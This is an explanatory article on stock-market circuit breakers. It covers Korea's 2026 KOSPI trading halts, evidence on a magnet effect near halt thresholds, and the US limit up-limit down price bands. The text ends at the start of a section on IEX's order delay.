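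The KOSPI set off six trading halts between 2000 and the end of 2025, and eleven in 2026, on 4 and 9 March, 8, 23 and 26 June, 7, 13, 28 and 29 July, 15 October and 6 November. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) called the November halt the tenth of the year, but 윤 (2026) counted it as the eleventh in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, using Korea Exchange information.

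Mixing up the two indices would not explain the lower number, because adding the KOSDAQ's halts would bring the total to at least 16. The KOSDAQ had at least five, all on days when the KOSPI also halted. The lower count seems to have been one short by the summer. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) described the halt of 29 July as the eighth, while Park (2026), in *Unprecedented Market Panic… KOSPI and KOSDAQ Trigger 'Circuit Breakers'*, correctly called it the ninth.

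November's halt appears to be the latest. On 23 November, the KOSPI was down about 5% when the exchange activated a separate pause on program trading, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). On 4 December, it closed 5.01% lower, according to 김's *코스피, 7거래일 만에 상승세 꺾여…5% 급락 마감* (2026). Neither fall reached the threshold for a market-wide halt.

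Price movements after reopening varied a great deal. On 9 March the fall had eased to 6.49% by 2:30 p.m., four hours after the halt, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker... KOSDAQ Down 5%* (2026). On 23 June the index lost about 10% over the day. It rebounded over the next two days and then triggered another halt on 26 June, according to 김's *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커* (2026). On 13 July it closed down 8.95%, below the level that triggered the halt, according to Kwon's *KOSPI Breaks Below 7,000… Seven Circuit Breakers Triggered This Year Alone* (2026).

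The worst case was on 28 July, when 뉴스토마토's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026) reported that trading stopped at 10:13 a.m. with the index at 6,213.51. The next day's figures in Kim's *All ants will die," screams erupt... unprecedented two-day consecutive 'circuit breaker'* (2026) imply that it closed at about 6,024, down 10.8%. The index opened higher the following morning but soon fell again, triggering Korea's first halts on consecutive days. It recovered some ground that day and closed 5.98% lower.

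Until this year, Korean investors could expect a quick rebound after a trading halt. The KOSPI rose on the next trading day after nine of the 12 halts before 13 July, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026). But after the halt of 7 July, it closed 4.9% down and lost another 5.4% the next day. These moves are weak evidence of the halts' effect, because rebounds often follow large falls even when trading isn't halted.

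The events of 6 November show how hard it is to separate the causes. The KOSPI opened 2.24% lower, and trading stopped three minutes later. At 9:48 a.m., shortly after trading resumed, the index was still down 7.79%. By the close it had recovered to 6.02% down (이, 2026, *코스피, 6%대 급락에 5050선 턱걸이 마감*). But at a meeting that began at 10:30, the government had decided to suspend the collateral rule on loans used to buy shares for three months (송, 2026, *증시 급락에 과도한 반대매매 막는다…“신용융자 담보비율 의무 3개월 면제*). Brokers normally sell a borrower's shares when collateral falls short, so suspending the rule could have reduced selling by itself.

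Koreans have argued more about why the halts keep happening than about whether they help. Analysts told Financial News that forced sales had made the falls worse, as had leveraged funds tied to two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. A fund that aims for twice a stock's daily return might have $100 of investors' money and $200 of exposure to the stock. If the stock falls 8%, the fund loses $16, which leaves it with $84 of investors' money and $184 of exposure. To bring its exposure back down to twice its money, or $168, it must sell $16 worth, and a 20-minute halt doesn't remove that obligation.

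After the July halts, regulators moved to tighten the rules on leveraged products. 노 (2026) reported in *레버리지만 잡는다고 되나"···'롤러코스피' 수습카드 요구 빗발* that investors also demanded a ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) and a public fund to support prices. Unlike a halt, these proposals would change who has to sell or who is ready to buy.

### What the extra minutes are for

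Defenders say halts give people time to raise cash, check information and find buyers. How much each of these helps depends on why prices are falling.

The time a halt gives investors to raise cash matters most to those who have borrowed. Borrowers with money in the bank can send it to their broker during the halt and avoid a forced sale. If their money is all in shares, they can't sell any while the market is closed, so the halt may only delay the forced sale.

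Time to check information helps most when prices fall because of a mistake or a false rumour, or for no obvious reason, as in May 2010. In March 2020 the bad news was real, and nobody could learn in 15 minutes how long the pandemic would last. Traders had also had all night to prepare for the three morning halts, because S&P 500 futures had already fallen to their overnight limit. In such cases, a lower price after the halt doesn't show that the halt failed. If companies really are worth less, a good reopening auction should produce a lower price, and a halt that pushed prices back up would only postpone the loss.

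The claim that halts help gather buyers has the best support. An auction matches a large sale with many bids at one price, whereas in continuous trading with few bids, the same sale would be filled at lower and lower prices. The normal auction volumes in March 2020 and the extra buying of badly hit stocks both fit this claim. But spreads were wider when trading resumed, so anyone who needed to trade immediately paid more. Some critics also argue that an approaching halt makes people rush to sell, as seems to have happened in China in 2016.

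Pausing trading to gather buyers helps only if buyers are missing, and a 7% fall is only a rough sign of that. Just before the midday halt of 18 March 2020, the quantities available at the best prices were close to January's levels for most types of stock and fund. By that measure the market still had liquidity, but the measure is imperfect. In 2010 the quantities at the best prices also looked healthy after orders at worse prices had disappeared. CME's Stop Logic responds more directly to a lack of liquidity.

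## Do traders sell faster because a halt is near?

Traders probably do sell faster when prices are near a threshold that would close the market for the rest of the day. China's stock market in January 2016 is the clearest case, and the US market on 27 October 1997 may be another. There is less reason to expect faster selling before a 15-minute halt, and studies of the four US halts in March 2020 contradict one another.

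The magnet effect, where it exists, is the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders fear being locked in. Suppose an index closed yesterday at 6,000 and has fallen 6% to 5,640, with a halt due at 5,580. A fund that needs cash by the evening would rather wait for more buyers, but a halt might stop it from selling in time, so it sells now and the index drops to 5,620. The halt is now closer, which gives other sellers more reason to hurry. Buyers have a reason to hold back because they may be unable to resell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare the downward spirals that halts are meant to contain with bank runs. A magnet effect would mean that a halt rule can itself start such a spiral.

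Falling prices also speed up for reasons unrelated to halts, such as stop-loss orders and worsening news. The magnet effect is only the part that the halt rule adds:

magnet effect = P(price reaches the threshold within h minutes, with the rule) − P(the same, without the rule)

P stands for probability. As with the calming effect of halts, nobody can observe the second term directly.

### Why a trader might sell early without panicking

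Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave an early theoretical argument that traders sell faster when a halt is near. In his model, investors need to trade for reasons of their own but can choose when. If a halt might block a later trade, they trade sooner, when fewer people are ready to take the other side. Each sale then moves the price further, so a circuit breaker can make prices more variable.

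*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) traces the effect to borrowing. Its model has two investors and one stock, which pays out at the end of the day. The optimist, whose beliefs are correct, owns 90% of the wealth. The pessimist expects the payout's daily growth to be two percentage points lower than the optimist does. The optimist therefore borrows from the pessimist to buy extra shares, and the pessimist sells short. If the price falls 5%, the market closes for the rest of the day.

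Without a halt rule, the price is an average of the two investors' valuations, weighted by wealth:

price = 1 / (w/A + (1 − w)/B)

Here A is the optimist's valuation, B is the pessimist's, and w is the optimist's share of the wealth. If the optimist values a share at $100 with three-quarters of the day left, the pessimist values it at about $98.50. If w is 0.9, the price is $99.85.

At the moment of a halt, the price is the lower of A and B. The optimist can't sell shares to cover his debts while the market is closed, and in the model the payout could fall by any amount in that time. He therefore sells shares to repay all his loans before the close. The pessimist owns only a tenth of the wealth, but he is the only possible buyer, so the price has to drop to $98.50, the price at which he is willing to put all his money into the stock.

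Both investors foresee this, so the price starts to fall before any halt. A quarter of the way through the day, the price near the threshold can be 1.2% lower than it would be without the rule, and volatility there is about 6% a day instead of just over 3%. The wider swings produce the magnet effect by making the price more likely to hit the threshold soon. The effect is weaker later in the day, because a halt would close the market for less time. Three-quarters of the way through, the price is at most 0.3% lower and volatility peaks at 4.5%.

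Some of these results depend heavily on the assumption that the payout could fall by any amount. When Chen and colleagues limited the worst possible fall over the day to about half, the optimist could safely keep some of his loans. The halt rule still lowered prices and raised volatility when he owned 30% or 60% of the wealth. But when he owned 90%, as in the main example, the rule raised prices and reduced volatility. The model also assumes a market that works perfectly, with no missing buyers or false rumours, so a halt has no problem to fix. It shows how a magnet effect could arise among sensible traders, but not whether halts do more harm than good.

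The published version of the paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, adds a test on trading data. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the test used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to the nearest threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading grew heavier and sharp downward moves became more likely.

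All of this fits the model, but distance from the threshold is a poor way to distinguish a magnet effect from ordinary momentum. The first US threshold was 7% below the previous close throughout those years, so a market near it had also just fallen by almost 7%, and volatility tends to be high after such a fall anyway.

### China's four-day experiment

After the crash of 2015, China's regulators introduced a market-wide halt that took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading ended for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January.

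| Local time | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Market opens | 9:30 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. |
| Index down 5%, trading stops | About 1:13 p.m. | About 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | About 1:28 p.m. | About 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes for the day | 1:34 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 4 January, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%, then six or seven minutes to fall another 2%. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that volume in those last minutes was the highest of the day. A broker said that investors had "rushed to the door" during the first stage of the halt. The durations are based on the time of the first halt in CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016) and the closing time in The TRADE's *Circuit breakers halt Chinese trading on first day* (2016).

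On 7 January the index fell 5% in the first 13 minutes, according to *China ‘circuit breaker’ halts share trading* (Stewart, 2016). The second threshold triggered almost immediately after the pause. Shanghai closed at 9:58, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016). Trading lasted only 14 minutes that day, the shortest on record in China, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

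Investors had other reasons to sell. DW's *China share trade halted* (2016) blamed weak manufacturing data for the first fall. Xie and Yiu's *Black debut as China markets suspend business after 7 per cent fall* (2016) reported that investors also feared the end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders, due that Friday. On 7 January the central bank set its reference rate for the yuan at the lowest level against the dollar since March 2011, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Overseas Trading* (2016). After the market closed that day, regulators also limited how much large shareholders could sell over three months. They removed the halt rule and one of the other reasons to sell at about the same time, so later prices are a poor guide to which mattered more.

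Bad news can explain why prices in China fell, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell so much faster after each pause. Sell orders that built up during the 15 minutes might explain some of the speed. But prices initially rose after two of the four US halts in March 2020, so heavy selling doesn't always follow a pause. The main difference in China was that a further fall of about 2% would stop trading until the next day.

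Researchers disagree about China too. Wang, Kim and colleagues judged the halts on both days unfavourably in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. A study summarised in Grafiati's *Academic literature on the topic 'Circuit breakers'* used intraday prices, found no magnet effect between the two thresholds, and concluded that China still needed a halt rule. With only two days of data, the result depends heavily on what a researcher assumes would have happened without the rule.

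### The search for a magnet in other markets

After the US trading halts of October 1997, SEC staff interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokers and three most active fund groups. The interviews, reported in *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), give evidence of motives that prices alone can't reveal. Firms that ran quantitative trading programs said the approaching threshold hadn't made them sell more or sooner, because their models didn't factor in halts. The staff called the evidence on the first halt mixed, but they shared the industry's suspicion that the second threshold had sped up selling. Some of that selling seems to have moved to futures, where orders were filled faster in the little time left before the halt.

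Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, compared orders in 100 NYSE stocks on those days with orders on the same weekdays in July and September. Before the first halt, traders sent more and larger market orders to sell, and cancelled more of their waiting orders to buy. A magnet effect would produce this pattern, but so would any steep fall, as the researchers acknowledged. Separating the two would have required comparison with an equally steep fall when no halt was expected, but their comparison days were ordinary. During the halt, traders cancelled more waiting orders than they placed, which counts against the idea that a halt gathers buyers.

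In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee suggested raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%, citing China. After March 2020, the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group decided this was unnecessary because it saw no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the S&P 500 had kept falling after each 7% halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold.

This reasoning is weak because a magnet effect concerns how fast traders sell before a halt, and where prices settle afterwards is little evidence of that. The low of 16 March, the only one close to 13%, also seems to have come during a slide in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 13% halt doesn't apply after 3:25 p.m., so traders probably had no halt left to fear. The fall on 11 March, which stopped short of the first threshold, is better evidence against an irresistible pull, though a modest pull is still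 possible. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, the only one that closes the market for the day, because the index has never come near it under the present rules.

Studies of trading just before the March 2020 halts disagree. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading at that point, but the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to accelerate towards the threshold. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to returns before nine halts in six countries that month and also found acceleration, but in most of their cases trading volume fell as the halt approached. Falling volume is hard to reconcile with a rush to sell, and it conflicts with the heavier trading that Chen and colleagues found in the E-mini.

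Acceleration is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a price moves purely at random and we select only the occasions when it reaches a threshold, its average distance from the threshold is proportional to the square root of the time left. It is twice as far away four minutes before reaching the threshold as one minute before, so on average it covers as much ground in the last minute as in the previous three. A study that looks only at halts that happened will therefore tend to find acceleration even if no trader is thinking about the halt. A fair test has to include the times when prices came close and turned back.

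Exchanges that limit how far each stock may move in a day provide many more of these near misses. Their limits also apply to both rises and falls, which helps separate the two explanations. In Chen and colleagues' model, a lower limit raises volatility but an upper limit reduces it, whereas ordinary momentum should speed up price moves in both directions. The results from such exchanges are mixed and don't show which explanation is right either.

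### Thresholds that give less reason to hurry

In both suspected cases of the magnet effect, a small further fall after the first halt would close the market for the day.

| Rule | First and second thresholds | Further fall needed after the first halt | What the second halt does |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2016 | 5% and 7% | 2.1% | Closes the market for the day |
| US, October 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 2.7% | Closed the market for the day, because it came in the last hour |
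| US, today | 7% and 13% | 6.5% | Stops trading for 15 minutes |

How wide the gap should be depends on how much prices normally move. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, told Vereckey that China should have set wider limits than the United States because its market is more volatile. Regulators can easily choose limits that are too tight. In the model, a tighter limit narrows the day's price range but increases volatility within it. It also makes halts more frequent than earlier price records would suggest, because the rule changes how traders behave.

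Shorter halts should also weaken the magnet effect. Two investors whose forecasts differ by 2% over a full trading day differ by less than 0.1% over 15 minutes, so a seller should lose little by being locked in for that long. This may be why the evidence for a magnet effect is weaker at the present US thresholds than in China. A seller who must meet a payment deadline within those 15 minutes would still have a reason to rush.

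A more drastic option is to keep the threshold secret, since traders can't rush to sell ahead of a price they don't know. But they would still know a halt was possible, and some might sell earlier to be safe. The first halt would also reveal the threshold, unless the exchange changed it afterwards. And anyone who learned the threshold in advance could profit at others' expense.

Exchanges can instead make the trigger harder to predict without hiding the rule. CME's dynamic circuit breakers limit how far a price may move within a rolling period, so the threshold moves with the market. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that when a product switches to this system, CME's contract data no longer list its limit prices, which were previously fixed for the day. Traders who know the rule can still estimate the limit, but it may move before the price reaches it.

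The trigger could also depend on something other than price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, found that a fixed price threshold draws the price toward it, and that a trigger based on volatility reduces the problem. Chen similarly advises regulators to look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. CME's Stop Logic worked this way in 2010. But investors find such triggers harder to understand and plan around than a 7% fall.

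Simple rules have drawbacks of their own, even when a pause lasts only seconds. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied E-mini prices around US inflation announcements from 2020 to 2025. They used the news to estimate how far each price should have moved, a benchmark that most studies of halts lack. When no pause followed the announcement, prices usually settled close to the benchmark. When CME's automatic limits interrupted trading, prices missed it much more often, mostly by moving too far. The pauses may have caused some of this overshooting, but a price that is already overshooting is also more likely to trigger a pause.

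## How do price bands stop a runaway stock while the market stays open?

A price band blocks trades at extreme prices and allows all others, so it can interrupt a sudden fall in one stock without halting the market. US exchanges have used them since April 2013, under the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan. In 2025, stocks and funds got stuck at the edge of their bands about 97,000 times, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Normal trading resumed within 15 seconds in roughly nine cases out of ten. In the rest, trading in the stock or fund paused for five minutes, and the evidence on those pauses is less favourable.

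### The procedure, step by step

The current rules appear in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). A central processor, which combines price data from all the exchanges, calculates the bands between 9:30 a.m. and 4:00 p.m. The first reference price of the day is normally the price in the stock's opening auction. After that, the procedure is as follows:

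1. The processor continuously averages the prices of all trades in the stock over the preceding five minutes.
2. If this average differs from the current reference price by at least 1%, and the current one has been in force for at least 30 seconds, the average becomes the new reference price.
3. The processor sets the lower limit at R × (1 − p) and the upper limit at R × (1 + p), where R is the reference price and p is a percentage from the table below. Every trading venue must prevent trades outside these limits.
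4. If the best offer falls to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper limit, the stock enters a "limit state" and the band stops moving.
5. If other traders take up all the orders at the limit within 15 seconds, or their owners cancel them, the limit state ends. The processor calculates a new band and trading continues.
6. If any of those orders remain after 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which applies on every venue. Venues can still display bids and offers during the pause.
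7. The listing exchange holds a reopening auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price.

| Type of security | Above $3.00 | $0.75 to $3.00 | Below $0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: stocks in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 (another large-company index) and heavily traded funds | 5% | 20% | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |
| Tier 2: almost everything else | 10% | 20% | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

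The previous day's closing price determines which column applies. The percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, except for Tier 2 securities above $3.00. Leveraged funds also get wider bands, so a fund that aims for twice an index's daily return has a band twice as wide.

### One stock, two outcomes

Suppose a Tier 1 stock has a reference price of $100, so it may trade between $95 and $105. At 11:00:00 a large sell order uses up every bid down to $95.00. The next bid is $94.60, but the band blocks a sale at that price, so the unsold shares wait as an offer at $95.00. The best offer is now at the lower limit, so the stock enters a limit state.

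If bargain hunters buy all of those shares within eight seconds, trading continues. The five-minute average might now be $98.80, which gives a new band of $93.86 to $103.74.

If nobody buys them, the pause starts at 11:00:15 and the reopening auction follows about five minutes later. The band doesn't apply to the auction, so the price can fall below $95. If buyers and sellers agree on $92, trading resumes with a band of $87.40 to $96.60.

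The 15 seconds therefore show whether buyers are only briefly missing. If they come back, the stock avoids a pause. Otherwise, trading pauses and the auction lets the price move to a new level.

A slower fall can stay within the band. Suppose a price drops by 1% every minute, with trades evenly spaced. The five-minute average is then about 2.5% above the latest price. Because the reference price changes only in steps of at least 1%, it can be about 3.5% above the latest price, which is still within a 5% band. The stock could lose 45% of its value in an hour without reaching its lower limit. The bands are designed to block sudden jumps caused by missing orders while letting prices respond to news, but a chain of automated selling could also get through if it were slow enough.

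### What can still trade

During the limit state in the example, anyone can buy at $95.00. Only sellers who would accept less have to wait, and every other stock trades normally. A market-wide halt would stop everyone from trading.

The band can also block one side of the market without triggering a limit state. In a "straddle state", either the best bid is below the lower limit while the best offer is inside the band, or the best offer is above the upper limit while the best bid is inside. Suppose the band is $95 to $105, the best bid is $94 and the best offer is $96. A buyer can trade immediately at $96, but a seller cannot trade at $94 and must wait for a bid of at least $95. The 15-second limit doesn't apply to a straddle state. The listing exchange may pause the stock if trading looks abnormal, but it doesn't have to.

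The LULD Plan Operating Committee, which includes the exchanges and FINRA, counted just over a million straddle states in 2025. It considers them much less important than limit states because they show only that the spread is wide when nobody is trading. The first 15 minutes of the day had 13 times as many straddle states per minute as the middle of the day, but that period accounted for only a third of the total. This only partly supports the committee's claim that they occur overwhelmingly at the opening.

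Some straddle states also last much longer than a pause. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) studied the system's early years. They found more than 4,000 straddle states that lasted over half an hour in Tier 2 securities in less than four months of 2014. During those periods, the securities were hard to sell quickly even though the market was open.

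### The pauses that the bands replaced

The single-stock pauses introduced after the Flash Crash were simpler. Any 10% move within five minutes triggered a pause. They began with S&P 500 stocks in June 2010 and covered almost all stocks a year later. They applied only between 9:45 a.m. and 3:35 p.m.

Under the old rule, a pause could start only after at least one trade occurred at an extreme price. A single mistaken trade could therefore stop everyone else from trading, and Moise and Flaherty report that this happened throughout the life of the rule. A price band should block the mistaken trade, and the 15-second wait should prevent many pauses that the old rule would have imposed.

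Moise and Flaherty tested whether the bands delivered these benefits by comparing the last four months of the old rule with two periods under LULD. The first was the summer of 2013, when the bands covered only Tier 1, and the second was the summer of 2014, when they covered both tiers for the whole trading day.

Tier 1 securities had significantly fewer pauses under LULD, even though most of them now had a 5% limit instead of a 10% trigger. This is consistent with the 15-second wait working, though calmer markets could have contributed. Tier 2 securities had significantly more pauses, perhaps partly because the bands also covered the opening minutes, when a disproportionate share of limit states and pauses occurred.

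The economists found no overall reduction in erroneous trades. They used cancelled trades as a stand-in because their data didn't show why a trade was cancelled. Cancellations fell in the summer of 2013 in both tiers, including the one that had no bands yet, so the bands probably weren't the cause. In 2014, when every stock had a band, there were more cancellations than under the old rule.

The exchanges assessed the same system more favourably. They found that cancelled trades had decreased, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). But they counted all of a security's cancelled trades in one day as a single event, whereas Moise and Flaherty counted each trade separately. Both results could be correct if bad trades became concentrated in fewer securities. The exchanges also cited an SEC analysis that found less extreme temporary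 volatility under LULD than under the 2010 pauses, although the result depended on the method. The SEC made the bands permanent in the 2019 order.

### 24 August 2015

The first severe test of the bands came on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after days of falling prices around the world. SEC staff examined that morning's trading in a research note that the law firm Katten dates to 29 December 2015.

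The note reported 1,278 LULD pauses, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 220 were in ordinary stocks and other securities, and 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of exchange-traded funds. These 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, so for many of them one pause and one auction didn't restore normal trading. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses.

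Arbitrageurs normally keep an exchange-traded fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they need current prices for those holdings. That morning, the NYSE's safeguards delayed trading in nearly half of the funds' underlying securities past the usual opening time. InvestmentNews blames the missing prices for the funds' rapid falls.

This can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, even though all the stocks listed on Nasdaq opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that trading paused in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds. They traced the pauses to a surge in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Pauses were more likely in funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 and less likely in funds whose shares changed hands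 often. This would fit a rush by investors to sell the whole market, in which the less actively traded funds ran out of buyers.

That October, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, acknowledged that some exchange-traded products had appeared to trade far below the value of their holdings, according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* (2015). The bands couldn't prevent this because they are based on a fund's own recent trades, not on the value of its holdings. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100 a share, but it opens at $80 because few buyers are present. For the first 15 minutes of the day, Tier 1 bands were then 10% wide on each side, so the fund could trade only between $72 and $88. A buyer willing to pay the fair price of $100 would have pushed the fund into a limit state at $88 and possibly into another pause. The bands can therefore slow a recovery as well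 as a fall, which may explain some of the repeated pauses.

Reopening was another weak point. At that time, other venues could resume trading a stock if the listing exchange hadn't reopened it within ten minutes. A commentator in Markets Media used "leaky band" to describe the disorder when trading restarts before the processor has published a new band. A 2017 amendment requires all venues to wait for a new band, which the commentator expected to reduce repeated pauses.

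### When the band itself is wrong

A price band works well only if its reference price is accurate. Until 2016, if a stock had no trade in its opening auction, the processor used the midpoint between the opening bid and offer as the reference price. For thinly traded stocks, the two could be very far apart.

Suppose a Tier 2 stock had closed at $20, and the first quotes the next morning were a bid of $10 and an offer of $50. The midpoint was $30, so the 20% band that then applied at the opening would have let the stock trade only between $24 and $36. Even if everyone still agreed that it was worth $20, it could not have traded at that price. Once a seller offered shares at $24 and found no buyer, the stock would have been on its way to a pause.

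Amendment 10 to the LULD plan replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. In this example, the band would have been $16 to $24, centered on the normal price. In *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, Hughes found that the frequency of trading pauses fell by more than 75% after the change. The drop was largest in Tier 2 and in the first half-hour of the day, where the faulty reference prices had been, so the amendment very probably caused it, and most of the earlier pauses had evidently been false alarms.

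Those false alarms also affect how we should read the earlier comparison with the 2010 pauses. Moise and Flaherty's data come from 2013 and 2014, so their high count for small stocks includes false alarms caused by a fault that a one-line rule change later fixed.

All venues take their bands from the central processor, so one wrong band can stop trading in a stock everywhere. On 3 June 2024, faulty bands triggered pauses in dozens of securities listed on the NYSE's exchanges. The plan has a fallback for when a listing exchange's systems can't reopen a stock after a pause, but it works only if the processor is calculating correctly. The processor waits until at least ten minutes after the pause began, then publishes a band three times the usual width for 30 seconds.

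### Do the five-minute pauses calm trading?

The most direct evidence is unfavourable. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used Nasdaq order books and the difference-in-differences method to study the pauses that US exchanges introduced after May 2010.

The researchers found that pauses improved price discovery, the process by which traders' orders move a price towards what the available information justifies. Pauses also tended to break a price trend and gave market makers a chance to revise their positions. But after trading resumed, volatility was higher and spreads were wider than they would have been without the pause. The researchers concluded that pauses don't cool markets off. They also found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause, so comparing a stock just before and just after one would miss part of the rule's effect.

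A pause can be worthwhile even if volatility rises afterward. If an auction produces a better price than continuous trading would have, some investors avoid a very bad trade, while others pay wider spreads for a time. Moise and Flaherty observed that prices usually returned to within the old band after a pause, which suggests that many pauses began with a temporary shortage of orders. They also cite Brogaard and Roshak, who found that the 2010 pauses made extreme price moves rarer but prices less efficient. These results support pauses as protection against the worst trades but offer little evidence that they calm people down.

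This makes the 15-second limit state more valuable, since it can protect investors from bad trades without pausing trading. It also makes the width of the band important, because a wider band lets more bad trades through and a narrower one causes more pauses.

The exchanges and the SEC disagreed about this balance in a case that ended in September 2024. The exchanges wanted to move nearly all exchange-traded products into Tier 1, which would have narrowed the usual band for about 2,000 of them from 10% to 5%. Their study found that these products reached their limits far less often than large companies' stocks did, so the wide bands seemed unnecessary. It estimated that narrower bands would have blocked trades worth between $37 million and $711 million. In most cases the price moved back within ten minutes, a sign that the investors had traded at a bad price.

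The SEC rejected the proposal for narrower bands in an order published in the Federal Register (2024). It objected that the exchanges had pooled all the trades, so a few very busy leveraged funds dominated the results. For the many funds that rarely trade, narrower bands might have halted trading when prices were moving for good reasons. The SEC didn't show that this would happen, but the exchanges had the burden of proof.

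### The bands in 2025

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's latest figures show how the system performs today.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29% |
| Five-minute pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22% |
| Pauses per 100 limit states | 11.7 | 11.1 | |

Securities averaged about one pause each in 2025, but the pauses were spread very unevenly. The roughly 1,000 large-company stocks in Tier 1 together had fewer than one pause every two days. Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more made up 41% of all securities but had about 65% of the pauses.

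The best evidence that the 15-second wait is useful is that only 11% of limit states led to a pause. If trading had paused as soon as a stock reached its limit, there could have been several times as many interruptions. The benefit is probably smaller than the percentage suggests, because one unsettled stock can enter and leave a limit state many times in a day. In 2024, the most volatile large-company stocks did so an average of 135 times a day, based on the 28 occasions when a stock was that volatile. An immediate pause would have replaced a series of these limit states with one interruption.

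The committee saw no need to change the percentages. The increases don't contradict that judgment, since average volatility also rose by about a fifth in most categories. But the report counts how often the bands took effect and doesn't estimate what prices would have done without them.

### A fixed band for the night

The bands apply only during the regular trading day, but US exchanges are extending their hours. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that Nasdaq, the NYSE's Arca exchange and others would start trading through the night at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026. Private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up 0.8% of US trading volume between April and June. With so few orders waiting, even a moderate sale could move a price a long way.

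The exchanges proposed separate overnight bands in May 2026. The SEC received no comments on the proposal, and its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved the bands on 5 August. They apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and use two reference prices, the official close and the last trade of standard size before 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $100 and drops to $90 by 7:45, it can trade overnight between $72 and $120. Very cheap stocks and leveraged funds get wider percentage bands.

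Unlike the daytime bands, these limits stay fixed all night, and reaching one doesn't trigger a pause. The exchanges left out automatic pauses because they expected too few traders for a good reopening auction. If orders keep arriving outside the band, the listing exchange may halt the stock. The halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session, so someone who needs to sell at 10 p.m. could have to wait until 4 a.m.

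The exchanges expect the bands to take effect only rarely. Using data from Blue Ocean, a private overnight venue, they found that the bands would have affected about one security a night, and none in the S&P 500. But Blue Ocean already rejects orders more than 20% from the evening price, so its records don't include the orders that a 20% band would block. The exchanges tried to account for this by counting trades beyond 18%, assuming that extreme orders would cluster near the limit.

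They plan to replace the fixed bands in 2027 with ones that move during the night and may be narrower. Until then, a stock with important news at midnight can move only as far as its limit. There is no band from 4 a.m. until the regular opening at 9:30, a period when many companies publish their results. The exchanges left this gap so that prices could respond freely to the news.

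## How does IEX's order delay work, and what does it protect against?

IEX, a US stock exchange, holds every incoming order for 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). This speed bump gives IEX time to update certain waiting orders before faster traders can trade against them at outdated prices, a practice called latency arbitrage. IEX did not build the delay to stop a cascade, and it is far too short for a person to act in.

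Trading costs fell on average when IEX became an exchange in 2016, but it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the delay.

### A race to an outdated price

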